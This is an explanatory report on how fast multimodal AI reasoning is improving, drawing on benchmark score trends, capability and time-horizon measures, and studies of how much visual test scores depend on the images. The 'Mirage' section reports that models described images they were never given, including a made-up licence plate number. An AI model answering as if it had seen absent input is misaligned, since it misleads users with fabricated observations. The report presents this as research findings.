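# Is AI progress in multimodal reasoning exponential, and can governance keep pace?

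## What would exponential growth in multimodal reasoning mean?

Multimodal reasoning is an AI system's ability to draw conclusions or act based on text together with images, video, audio or a computer screen. Most systems with this ability grew out of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which at first handled only text. How fast they improve matters for governance, meaning the laws, company commitments and safety tests that set limits on AI. A law takes time to draft and more time to apply. If the systems it covers double in ability every few months, they will be quite unlike the ones its drafters knew by the time it takes effect.

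People who follow AI often call its progress exponential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recount how one widely shared chart persuaded many readers of this, and how the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That chart covers software tasks, so a claim about images, video or screens needs separate evidence. A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in the same amount of time (the doubling time), so anyone who claims that multimodal reasoning is growing exponentially has to specify what they are measuring.

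### What the ability covers

In a multimodal reasoning problem, a model might get a picture of an electric circuit and a written question about the current through one resistor. It has to read the layout from the picture and supply the physics itself. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,500 college-level problems with images, drawn from 30 subjects. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) describes the usual format as four possible answers per problem.

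Questions about video also require a model to follow events over time. To say which ingredient a cook added after the onions, for example, the model must find two moments in a clip and put them in order. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a comparison of AI progress in several fields by the research non-profit METR, includes Video-MME, a test with clips of up to an hour. It also includes OSWorld, in which the model receives a picture of a desktop and an instruction, such as to sort a spreadsheet by its second column, and has to respond with mouse clicks and keystrokes.

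Recognising what is in a picture is only part of multimodal reasoning. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) studies only inference from facts presented in different modalities. The models it tested reliably recognised the facts in each modality but had trouble combining them. A high score on a recognition test is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

A language model represents each token (a short piece of text) as a list of numbers, so developers have to convert images into similar lists. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common method. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that the list also carries some information about the patch's surroundings. A connecting component passes the results to the language model, which processes them along with the words of the question and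 produces its answer one token at a time.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Google's Gemma 3. The model splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a small label on a diagram may have to share its token with its surroundings. For video, the encoder does the same with a series of frames.

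### Percentage scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. To interpret this percentage, researchers often ask people to attempt the same tasks and use their score, or the time they take, as the human baseline. The baseline score can be well below 100%. On OSWorld, for example, people completed 72.36% of the tasks. The baseline also depends a good deal on who the people are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the engineers who maintained it.

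A benchmark score measured as a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. A score that starts at 10% and doubles every year reaches 80% after three years and cannot double again. A test with four options per question leaves room for only two doublings, because blind guessing already earns 25%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) add in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that faulty questions can keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

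A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Benchmarks also fail to distinguish between models that score near zero. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

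Steady progress can look like a slowdown well before saturation. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, so that scores rise from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 12.5 and then 6.25, and a chart of the scores flattens out, even though the error rate is falling exponentially. Someone who uses these models to read 1,000 invoices a day would still see the number they have to correct halve with each new model, from 500 to 250 to 125.

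### The capability index

One way round the ceiling is to combine many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single score per model. Ho and colleagues do this with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can rank two models that have no test in common.

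Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and the best score has risen linearly, at a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI.

The index's zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every C and every D would not change any prediction, so a model scoring 150 is not "15% more capable" than one scoring 130, and a doubling of the index would have no meaning. One can still ask whether the index rises in equal steps. Epoch AI holds that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on using a logistic curve to link scores with capability, and a different S-shaped curve would space the models somewhat differently.

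The index also relies on the assumption that one number can summarize a model's capability, and Ho and colleagues found exceptions. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, several of Anthropic's Claude models scored below what their general capability predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored above it. A general index could therefore rise for some time because of gains in coding and mathematics while visual ability lagged behind.

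### The time horizon

The strongest claims of exponential growth rest on a different quantity. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time skilled people need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure for software tasks, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They collected more than 800 timed human attempts, 2,529 hours in all, and took an average of the successful times for each task (the geometric mean, which limits the pull of one very slow attempt). Where they had no usable human time, they relied on an estimate. Then they ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

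logit p = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- b is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

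A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the bracketed term is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. METR estimates that b averages roughly 0.6 on its software tasks.

For a model with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6, a 30-minute task is one doubling below the horizon, so logit p = 0.6 and the chance of success is about 65%. A 60-minute task is at the horizon, so logit p = 0 and the chance is 50%. A 240-minute task is two doublings above the horizon, so logit p = −1.2 and the chance is about 23%. The same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This fits the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

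A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

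The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model, which may not hold for multimodal tasks. It seems to fail for video, at least if clip length stands in for human time. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos of more than 1,000 minutes. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, since the question stays about the same size. People with a video player can also skip ahead, so clip length is a poor guide to how long they would need. METR thinks a plain percentage may be more informative in such cases. A claim that video understanding "doubles every few months" would therefore have to be about some other quantity.

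### Exponential on which scale?

The same progress can look linear on the index and exponential when measured by time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for models that had both, and found that the formula time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the index score, fitted fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40. Epoch AI gives a rougher rule for its rescaled index, on which a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rule, if four successive models scored 130, 135, 140 and 145 and the first had a horizon of 30 minutes, the others would have horizons of one, two and four hours.

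The same progress follows a third curve when it is measured as a percentage score. If the horizon starts at 60 minutes and doubles with every new model, and each model is tested on a benchmark of only four-hour tasks, then with b = 0.6 the scores are 23%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 77%, 86% and 92%. The gains grow slightly at first and then shrink, while the horizon keeps doubling.

The exponential growth in time horizons is still an empirical finding. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the models' release dates aren't used to calculate their horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a regular upward path. It is harder to say how much improvement a doubling represents. If the horizon in the example above rises from 60 to 120 minutes, success on one-hour tasks goes from 50% to 65%, and on four-hour tasks from 23% to 35%. That is a real improvement, but nowhere near twice the ability in any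 ordinary sense. The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. When Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were of nearly the same difficulty for the systems. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

An employer who pays by the hour has some reason to care about the time horizon in minutes rather than its logarithm. The choice matters less to a regulator who wants to know when models will manage a particular dangerous task, because the trend passes that task on the same date whichever one the chart shows. That date does depend on the path of the trend. The table shows three invented paths for a time horizon, in minutes.

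| Half-years from start | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 40 | 44 | 34 |
| 3 | 80 | 106 | 57 |
| 4 | 160 | 275 | 85 |
| 5 | 320 | 769 | 113 |
| 6 | 640 | 2,306 | 136 |

In the exponential column, the horizon doubles every half-year. In the next column, the multiplier starts at 2 and grows by 0.2 each time, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The logistic column follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 170 minutes. Its gains increase until the inflection point at 85 minutes, half the ceiling, and then shrink. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, where each doubling has the same height, the exponential path is straight, the faster one bends upwards and the logistic one bends downwards.

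For the first year and a half, the other two paths stay within a factor of two of the exponential one. METR (2026) says its estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so no single measurement from that period could show which path the models were on, though a long series of them might. The ceiling is even harder to estimate, because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. METR warns that with data from only that part, small differences can produce very different estimates of it.

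## How fast have scores on image and video tests risen?

In 2024 the best models got a little over half of the questions right on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of college-level reasoning about images. By late 2026 they got about 90% right, and the error rate had halved roughly once a year. Scores on other direct tests of multimodal reasoning, covering visual mathematics and video, have climbed to similar levels. On tests of elementary vision, such as following one line through a tangle, the best model still failed half the time in January 2026, though those scores have since risen quickly too.

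### Building a harder MMMU

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, scored 69.1% on the original MMMU. *MMMU-Pro* suggests that shortcuts may explain part of such scores, since models could answer some questions from the text alone. It rebuilds the test in three steps.

First they gave the questions, without the pictures, to four text-only models. Each model tried every question ten times, and the team threw out any question that at least three of the four models each got right more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 in each of 30 subjects.

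Next they raised the number of answer options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human reviewers checked the results in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.

In the last step, people displayed each question on a screen and took a photo or screenshot of it, varying the background, font and text size. The model receives only this image and must read the question from it. A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its results on the ten-option questions and on the photos and screenshots.

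GPT-4o's score fell at each step, from 69.1% on MMMU to 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The last two scores average about 52%, roughly 17 points below its MMMU score. Across all the models in the study, the drop ranged from 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.9 points for a much weaker open model.

The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score more than the other changes did, and fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If GPT-4o had known the answers to 53% of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have scored about 65% with four options and 59% with ten. Its actual score of 54% suggests that it had also been getting some questions right by ruling out weak options, which is harder when more of the options are plausible. The screenshots lowered GPT-4o's score by about 4 points and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's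 by 14. Telling the models to copy out the text before answering made little difference, so misreading the text was probably not the problem.

The human baseline for MMMU-Pro is an estimate, because the team did not retest the experts, who had scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on MMMU. They kept the experts' old answers where the experts had written out their working, and replaced the others with a random pick from the longer list of options. They also assumed that people would do just as well with screenshots. The resulting estimate ranges from 73.0% to 85.4%.

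### The fall in the error rate

Vals AI, an independent testing company, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *MMMU-Pro* leaderboard, with 90.6% on 1 September 2026. That is slightly above the best experts' score on MMMU. The top ten models are within 2.5 points of each other, and each score has a standard deviation of about one point, so their order means little. Vals AI considers the test saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, still does. In late November 2026, its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, both with 89%. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 92.8% on the original MMMU.

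If we take the scores at face value, the error rate on MMMU-Pro fell from 48% in September 2024 to about 9% in September 2026. It halved about 2.4 times in 24 months, or once every ten months.

That figure somewhat overstates the pace, because it compares scores from two versions of the test. GPT-4o's 52% comes from the questions with ten options and the screenshots, while Vals AI uses the easier version with four options. On Vals AI's leaderboard, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 64.0%. The error rate there fell from 36.0% for that model to 9.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, halving every 13 months. Artificial Analysis seems to use a harder version than Vals AI, since the same models score lower. According to the *MMMU-Pro* page of CodeSOTA, a site that collects test results, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro 80%, while Vals AI gave it 87.5%. If Artificial Analysis's 89% is comparable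 with GPT-4o's 52%, the error rate halved about every 12 months.

The improvement was also uneven. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the error rate fell from 36.0% to 12.5% between August 2024 and November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Over that period it halved every ten months. In the next ten months it fell only to 9.4%, and at that rate it would take about two years to halve.

Wrong answer keys could produce much of this slowdown. If the key were wrong on 5% of the questions and models always lost the point on them, the models' real errors would have fallen from 7.5% to 4.4% over the last ten months, and the halving time would be about one year instead of two. On the other hand, the questions are public, so some may have ended up in the models' training data, which would lower the error rate without any gain in ability.

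The choice of evaluator affects scores about as much as a year of progress. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.3% in Vals AI's test, an error rate of 10.7%. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's July 2026 description of its own model of that name, gives Claude Fable 5 only 81.2%, an error rate of 18.8%. That score rose to 86.5% when Moonshot AI let Claude Fable 5 write and run Python programs.

Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the ten-option questions rose from 42.7% to 55.0% when the MMMU-Pro team asked it to reason step by step. Some scores probably reflect a technical fault. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, worse than blind guessing, although a smaller model from the same family scored 81.9%.

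### Mathematics and video

MathVision consists of mathematics problems with diagrams. The early scores available here are for Kimi-VL, a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives its score as 36.8% in April 2025, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking-2506* gives 56.9% for a revised version a few months later. On MathVista, an easier test of the same kind, the two versions scored 71.3% and 80.1%. These figures show how quickly one small model improved, but larger models probably scored much higher at the time.

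In January 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* listed Gemini 3 Pro as the top scorer on MathVision, with 86.1%. In the company's July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.8%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.6% using Python. Excluding the Python result, the lowest error rate fell from 13.9% to 4.2% in six months, halving about every three and a half months.

Yet between the same two comparisons, the best score on MMMU-Pro without Python rose only from 81.0% to 83.0%. At that rate, the error rate would take about three years to halve. If Moonshot AI ran both rounds in the same way, the halving time differed by a factor of ten between two image-reasoning tests over the same half-year, so multimodal reasoning does not improve at a single rate.

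One possible reason is that mathematics benefits more from long chains of reasoning. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step on MMMU-Pro, its score rose by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but by only 1.6 points in art and design. A question about the style of a painting depends more on knowledge and accurate perception of the picture than on extended reasoning.

There is less data for video. On Video-MME, the revised Kimi-VL scored 71.9% in 2025. By July 2026, Moonshot AI had reported 90.0% for Kimi K3 and 89.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models also received the subtitles. Subtitles contain some of the answers, so part of the rise may come from easier conditions. The scores rose, but they aren't comparable enough to calculate a halving time.

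The table lists the main scores. Dates for Vals AI scores are model dates, and all others are publication dates. A dash means the score's source gives no human baseline.

| Test | Date | Model | Score (%) | Human baseline (%) | Run or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Sep 2024 | GPT-4o | 69.1 | 76.2–88.6 | *MMMU-Pro* |
| MMMU | Jan 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 | 76.2–88.6 | Chen and colleagues |
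| MMMU-Pro, ten options and screenshots | Sep 2024 | GPT-4o | 51.9 | 73.0–85.4 (estimate) | *MMMU-Pro* |
| MMMU-Pro, version not stated | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 89 | – | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 64.0 | 76.2–88.6 (from MMMU) | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 76.2–88.6 (from MMMU) | Vals AI |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.6 | 76.2–88.6 (from MMMU) | Vals AI |
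| MathVision | Apr 2025 | Kimi-VL (small) | 36.8 | – | *Kimi-VL Technical Report* |
| MathVision | Jan 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1 | – | Moonshot AI |
| MathVision | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.8 | – | Moonshot AI |
| Video-MME | Mid-2025 | Kimi-VL, revised (small) | 71.9 | – | Moonshot AI |
| Video-MME, with subtitles | Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 90.0 | – | Moonshot AI |

### Elementary vision

MMMU and MathVision test knowledge and calculation as well as sight. Chen and colleagues designed BabyVision to require as little knowledge as possible. It contains 388 questions of 22 types, which fall into four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional structures, and recognising patterns. In one question, the model must follow tangled lines to find which bin each piece of rubbish goes into. In others, it must count the blocks in a stack, including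 the hidden ones, or find the one shape in a grid that differs from the rest.

The researchers started from about 100 example images based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 similar images from the internet and discarded those that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. About two-thirds of the questions are not multiple choice, so guessing helps very little.

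Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1% on the full test. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On block counting, where people made no mistakes, the best model scored 20.5%. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 83% on MMMU-Pro with four options, according to Vals AI, so a model can do well on college-level questions about pictures and still fail at tasks most adults find trivial.

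The study also compared the models with 80 children from one school, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds averaged about 40%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview about 45% and six-year-olds about 65%. The children had 45 minutes to answer only 20 of the questions. The gap between the model and the six-year-olds therefore amounts to about four questions, which makes this comparison much rougher than the one with adults.

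Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models translate an image into language before they reason about it and lose whatever doesn't fit into words. Words can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a line, so a model that describes a tangle of lines as a series of left and right turns can easily switch to another line at a crossing.

A training experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers, which tends to encourage longer reasoning in words. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on the line and path questions fell from 10.8% to 9.6%, as one would expect if longer reasoning in words doesn't help there.

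Other results fit this explanation less well. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could answer by drawing on the picture, which should avoid the need for words. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none of them solved a single maze. Generators may be poor at these puzzles for other reasons, but drawing alone didn't remove the difficulty. An image also doesn't have to be turned into words before it enters the language model. Some of the detail may disappear earlier, when resizing or averaging neighbouring patches blurs the picture.

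### A limit or a delay?

BabyVision scores rose sharply within months. By June 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 ranked first on LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page with 68.5%, though it is unclear whether the model had tools. In July, Moonshot AI reported that, with Python, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. The best score was less than 4 points below the adult average. A website that began using line-tracing puzzles to block bots in January would have had about six months before models could solve most of them.

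The models in the January study had no such tools, so these gains don't come from better vision alone. With Python, a model can enlarge part of an image, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or run a standard search algorithm on a maze. Moonshot AI's comparison doesn't separate the effects of tools and better vision on BabyVision scores, but it does for ZeroBench, a set of visual questions meant to be extremely hard for models. Claude Fable 5 solved 23% of these without Python and 46% with it, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A large share of the rise on BabyVision could therefore come from the tools. This distinction matters for claims about how fast visual ability itself is growing, but it matters little for concerns about what a model can do in practice, since the model will usually have tools available.

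*ResVision* (November 2026) gives a better idea of which weaknesses are easy to fix by testing four models with and without a change to how images are resized and inspected. With the change, the models' average on BabyVision, weighted by the number of questions of each kind, rose from about 44% to 72%. The gain was largest where fine detail matters most. The average for telling similar shapes apart rose from 42.3% to 78.1%, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how the models received the image. The average for following lines and paths rose only from 40.0% to 50.7%, while adults scored 94.6%.

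Low scores on elementary vision tests were thus mostly temporary where the problem was lost detail or where a short program can do the task. Difficulty following a line without help may last longer, although ten months of results are not enough to be sure.

Other tests also show gaps in perception. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic perception, the best model in July 2026 scored 59.7%, but the test has no human baseline, so it is hard to know how bad that is. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026) gave Kimi K3 46.0% for counting in November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6%. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, uses its own set of images, so these scores aren't comparable with BabyVision's.

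Progress has also been slower at naming exactly what is in a picture. In WorldVQA, a model must name the breed of a dog or the species of a bird, and a general answer such as "dog" counts as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro led in February 2026 with 47.4%, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. In July the best score in Moonshot AI's comparison was 56.7%, on a variant of the test that forces the model to answer. The test mainly measures what a model has memorised, so better reasoning about the image would do little to raise the score.

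## How much of a visual test score depends on seeing the image?

On six widely used image and video benchmarks, leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy after researchers removed the images. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and others came from clues in the wording of the questions. These results are a good reason to distrust the benchmarks as measures of sight, but they don't show that the models can't see. On tests whose questions contain few such clues, models do much worse without the image.

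### Testing without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March, tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the benchmarks cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The others cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and general medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). Each model took each test twice with the same instructions. In one of the runs the researchers left out the images or video frames and didn't mention that they were missing. They then calculated a "mirage score":

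mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

A model's mirage score is its accuracy without the images as a percentage of its accuracy with them, so a model that gets 80% of the questions right with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. Each model's average mirage score over the six benchmarks was between 70% and 80%. Each benchmark's average over the four models was between 60% and 99%, with the medical tests near the top of that range.

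The name comes from the models' tendency to describe pictures they weren't given. To measure this, the researchers wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to a larger group of models without any images. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply admitted that the image was missing or expressed any doubt. Every model answered as if it had seen a picture more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to read a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas plate that didn't exist. Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence", which is common in such tests, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

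### Clues in the text

The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its picture. One of the 522 visual tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) is to identify what created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra suggested a flash flood or a mudslide, which fits the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" well enough. It also cited uprooted trees as evidence, and guessed correctly about those too.

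Other clues come from the test as a whole. Some diagnoses are more common than others, and the people or programs that write the questions may follow patterns, such as making the correct option longer. Models may also have met the questions in training. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two medical tests when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about those particular tests.

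To test how well a model can score using such patterns alone, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, the model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

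The comparison is uneven because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably had no such practice. The model's success shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be inferred from the text, but it is weak evidence about how well the radiologists or the larger models read X-rays.

Test designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method probably misses some of them. With the images removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was warned that they were missing than when it wasn't, on all three benchmarks where the researchers compared the two. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers think that a warned model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues, while an unwarned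 one behaves as if the picture were there and so draws on less obvious associations. But the warning also asked the model to write down a reason for its choice, which may explain part of the difference.

### Allowing for luck

The mirage score counts lucky guesses in full. The 430 questions from VQA-RAD all have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

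*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score from both results:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

For one small model, the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse had almost the same ratio before the correction, at 0.83 and 0.85. After it, the ratios were 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

Asadi and colleagues published the figures needed to apply the same correction to three of their models. The table uses a chance score of 25% for MMMU-Pro, which had four options per question in this study, and 20% for the other two tests, which had five. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in percentage points.

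| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Gain from images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36 | 55 | 35 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 18 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 19 | 71 | 57 |
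| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 37 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 22 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 17 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 40 | 49 | 31 |

These figures also contradict one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's gain exceeded its accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

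Luck explains only part of the scores models get without images. MMMU-Pro leaves out many questions that text-only models could answer, yet all three models scored about 20 points or more above chance without its images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* also tested models on questions without answer options, where random guessing earns almost nothing. Without the images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

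### Removing the weak questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks fairer. Every model being compared first takes the test without images. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right and run the models on the rest, this time with images. Optionally, they also train a text-only model on the deleted questions, along with the benchmark's training questions if there are any, and remove any remaining questions that model can answer.

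B-Clean, without its optional step, removed 75% of the questions from MMMU-Pro, 77% from MicroVQA and 74% from MedXpertQA-MM, the three tests in the table. The models' ranking changed on two of the three.

Many of the deleted questions may have been good. If three models picked at random from four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). B-Clean would therefore delete more than half of a four-option test even if the questions' text contained no clues.

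Scores on the questions left after B-Clean are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The low score may not mean that GPT-5.1 can't use the images, because B-Clean itself pushes scores down. It deletes every question a model gets right without images, so a model that gave the same answers with and without them would score zero on the cleaned test.

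B-Clean discards evidence that a model uses images. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly. B-Clean kept 240 questions, including only 37 of those 641, and deleted the other 604. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered only 456 questions correctly, so it got at least 148 of the deleted questions right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean deleted these because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

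Designers can also check for clues to the answers in a test's text before they publish it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes splitting a new test into parts, training a program on the text and answers of all but one part, and having it predict the answers in the part left out. If it beats chance, the text contains patterns that a model could learn. The ordinary check, giving a model the test without images, can't show which questions a model could answer after learning those patterns.

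Filtering doesn't catch everything, however. MMStar's designers removed questions that models could answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that models were still exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 303 of the benchmark's 1,500 questions, though the models may miss some of these either way.

### A weak test or a blind model?

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the Stanford study "damning" and concluded that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques. The Decoder, in *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, interpreted the results to mean that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of the models' performance.

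The mirage score doesn't show that a model can't see images or that it ignores them when it has them. Someone asked about the colour of the bananas in a photo could say "yellow" without looking, but they may still be able to see the photo and choose to look at it. In the same way, a model may use the image on a question it could have answered without one. The researchers explicitly say they don't claim that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science (*AI 'mirages'*) that models are "very good at interpreting images".

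The cleaned version of MMMU-Pro supports him. None of the three models had answered any of its 428 questions correctly without the image, yet with images they scored between 67% and 73%. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models lost between 34 and 61 percentage points without the image, even on the easiest questions. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra without images passed only four of the 522 tasks on all three attempts, so it is possible to write visual questions that are hard to answer from the text alone.

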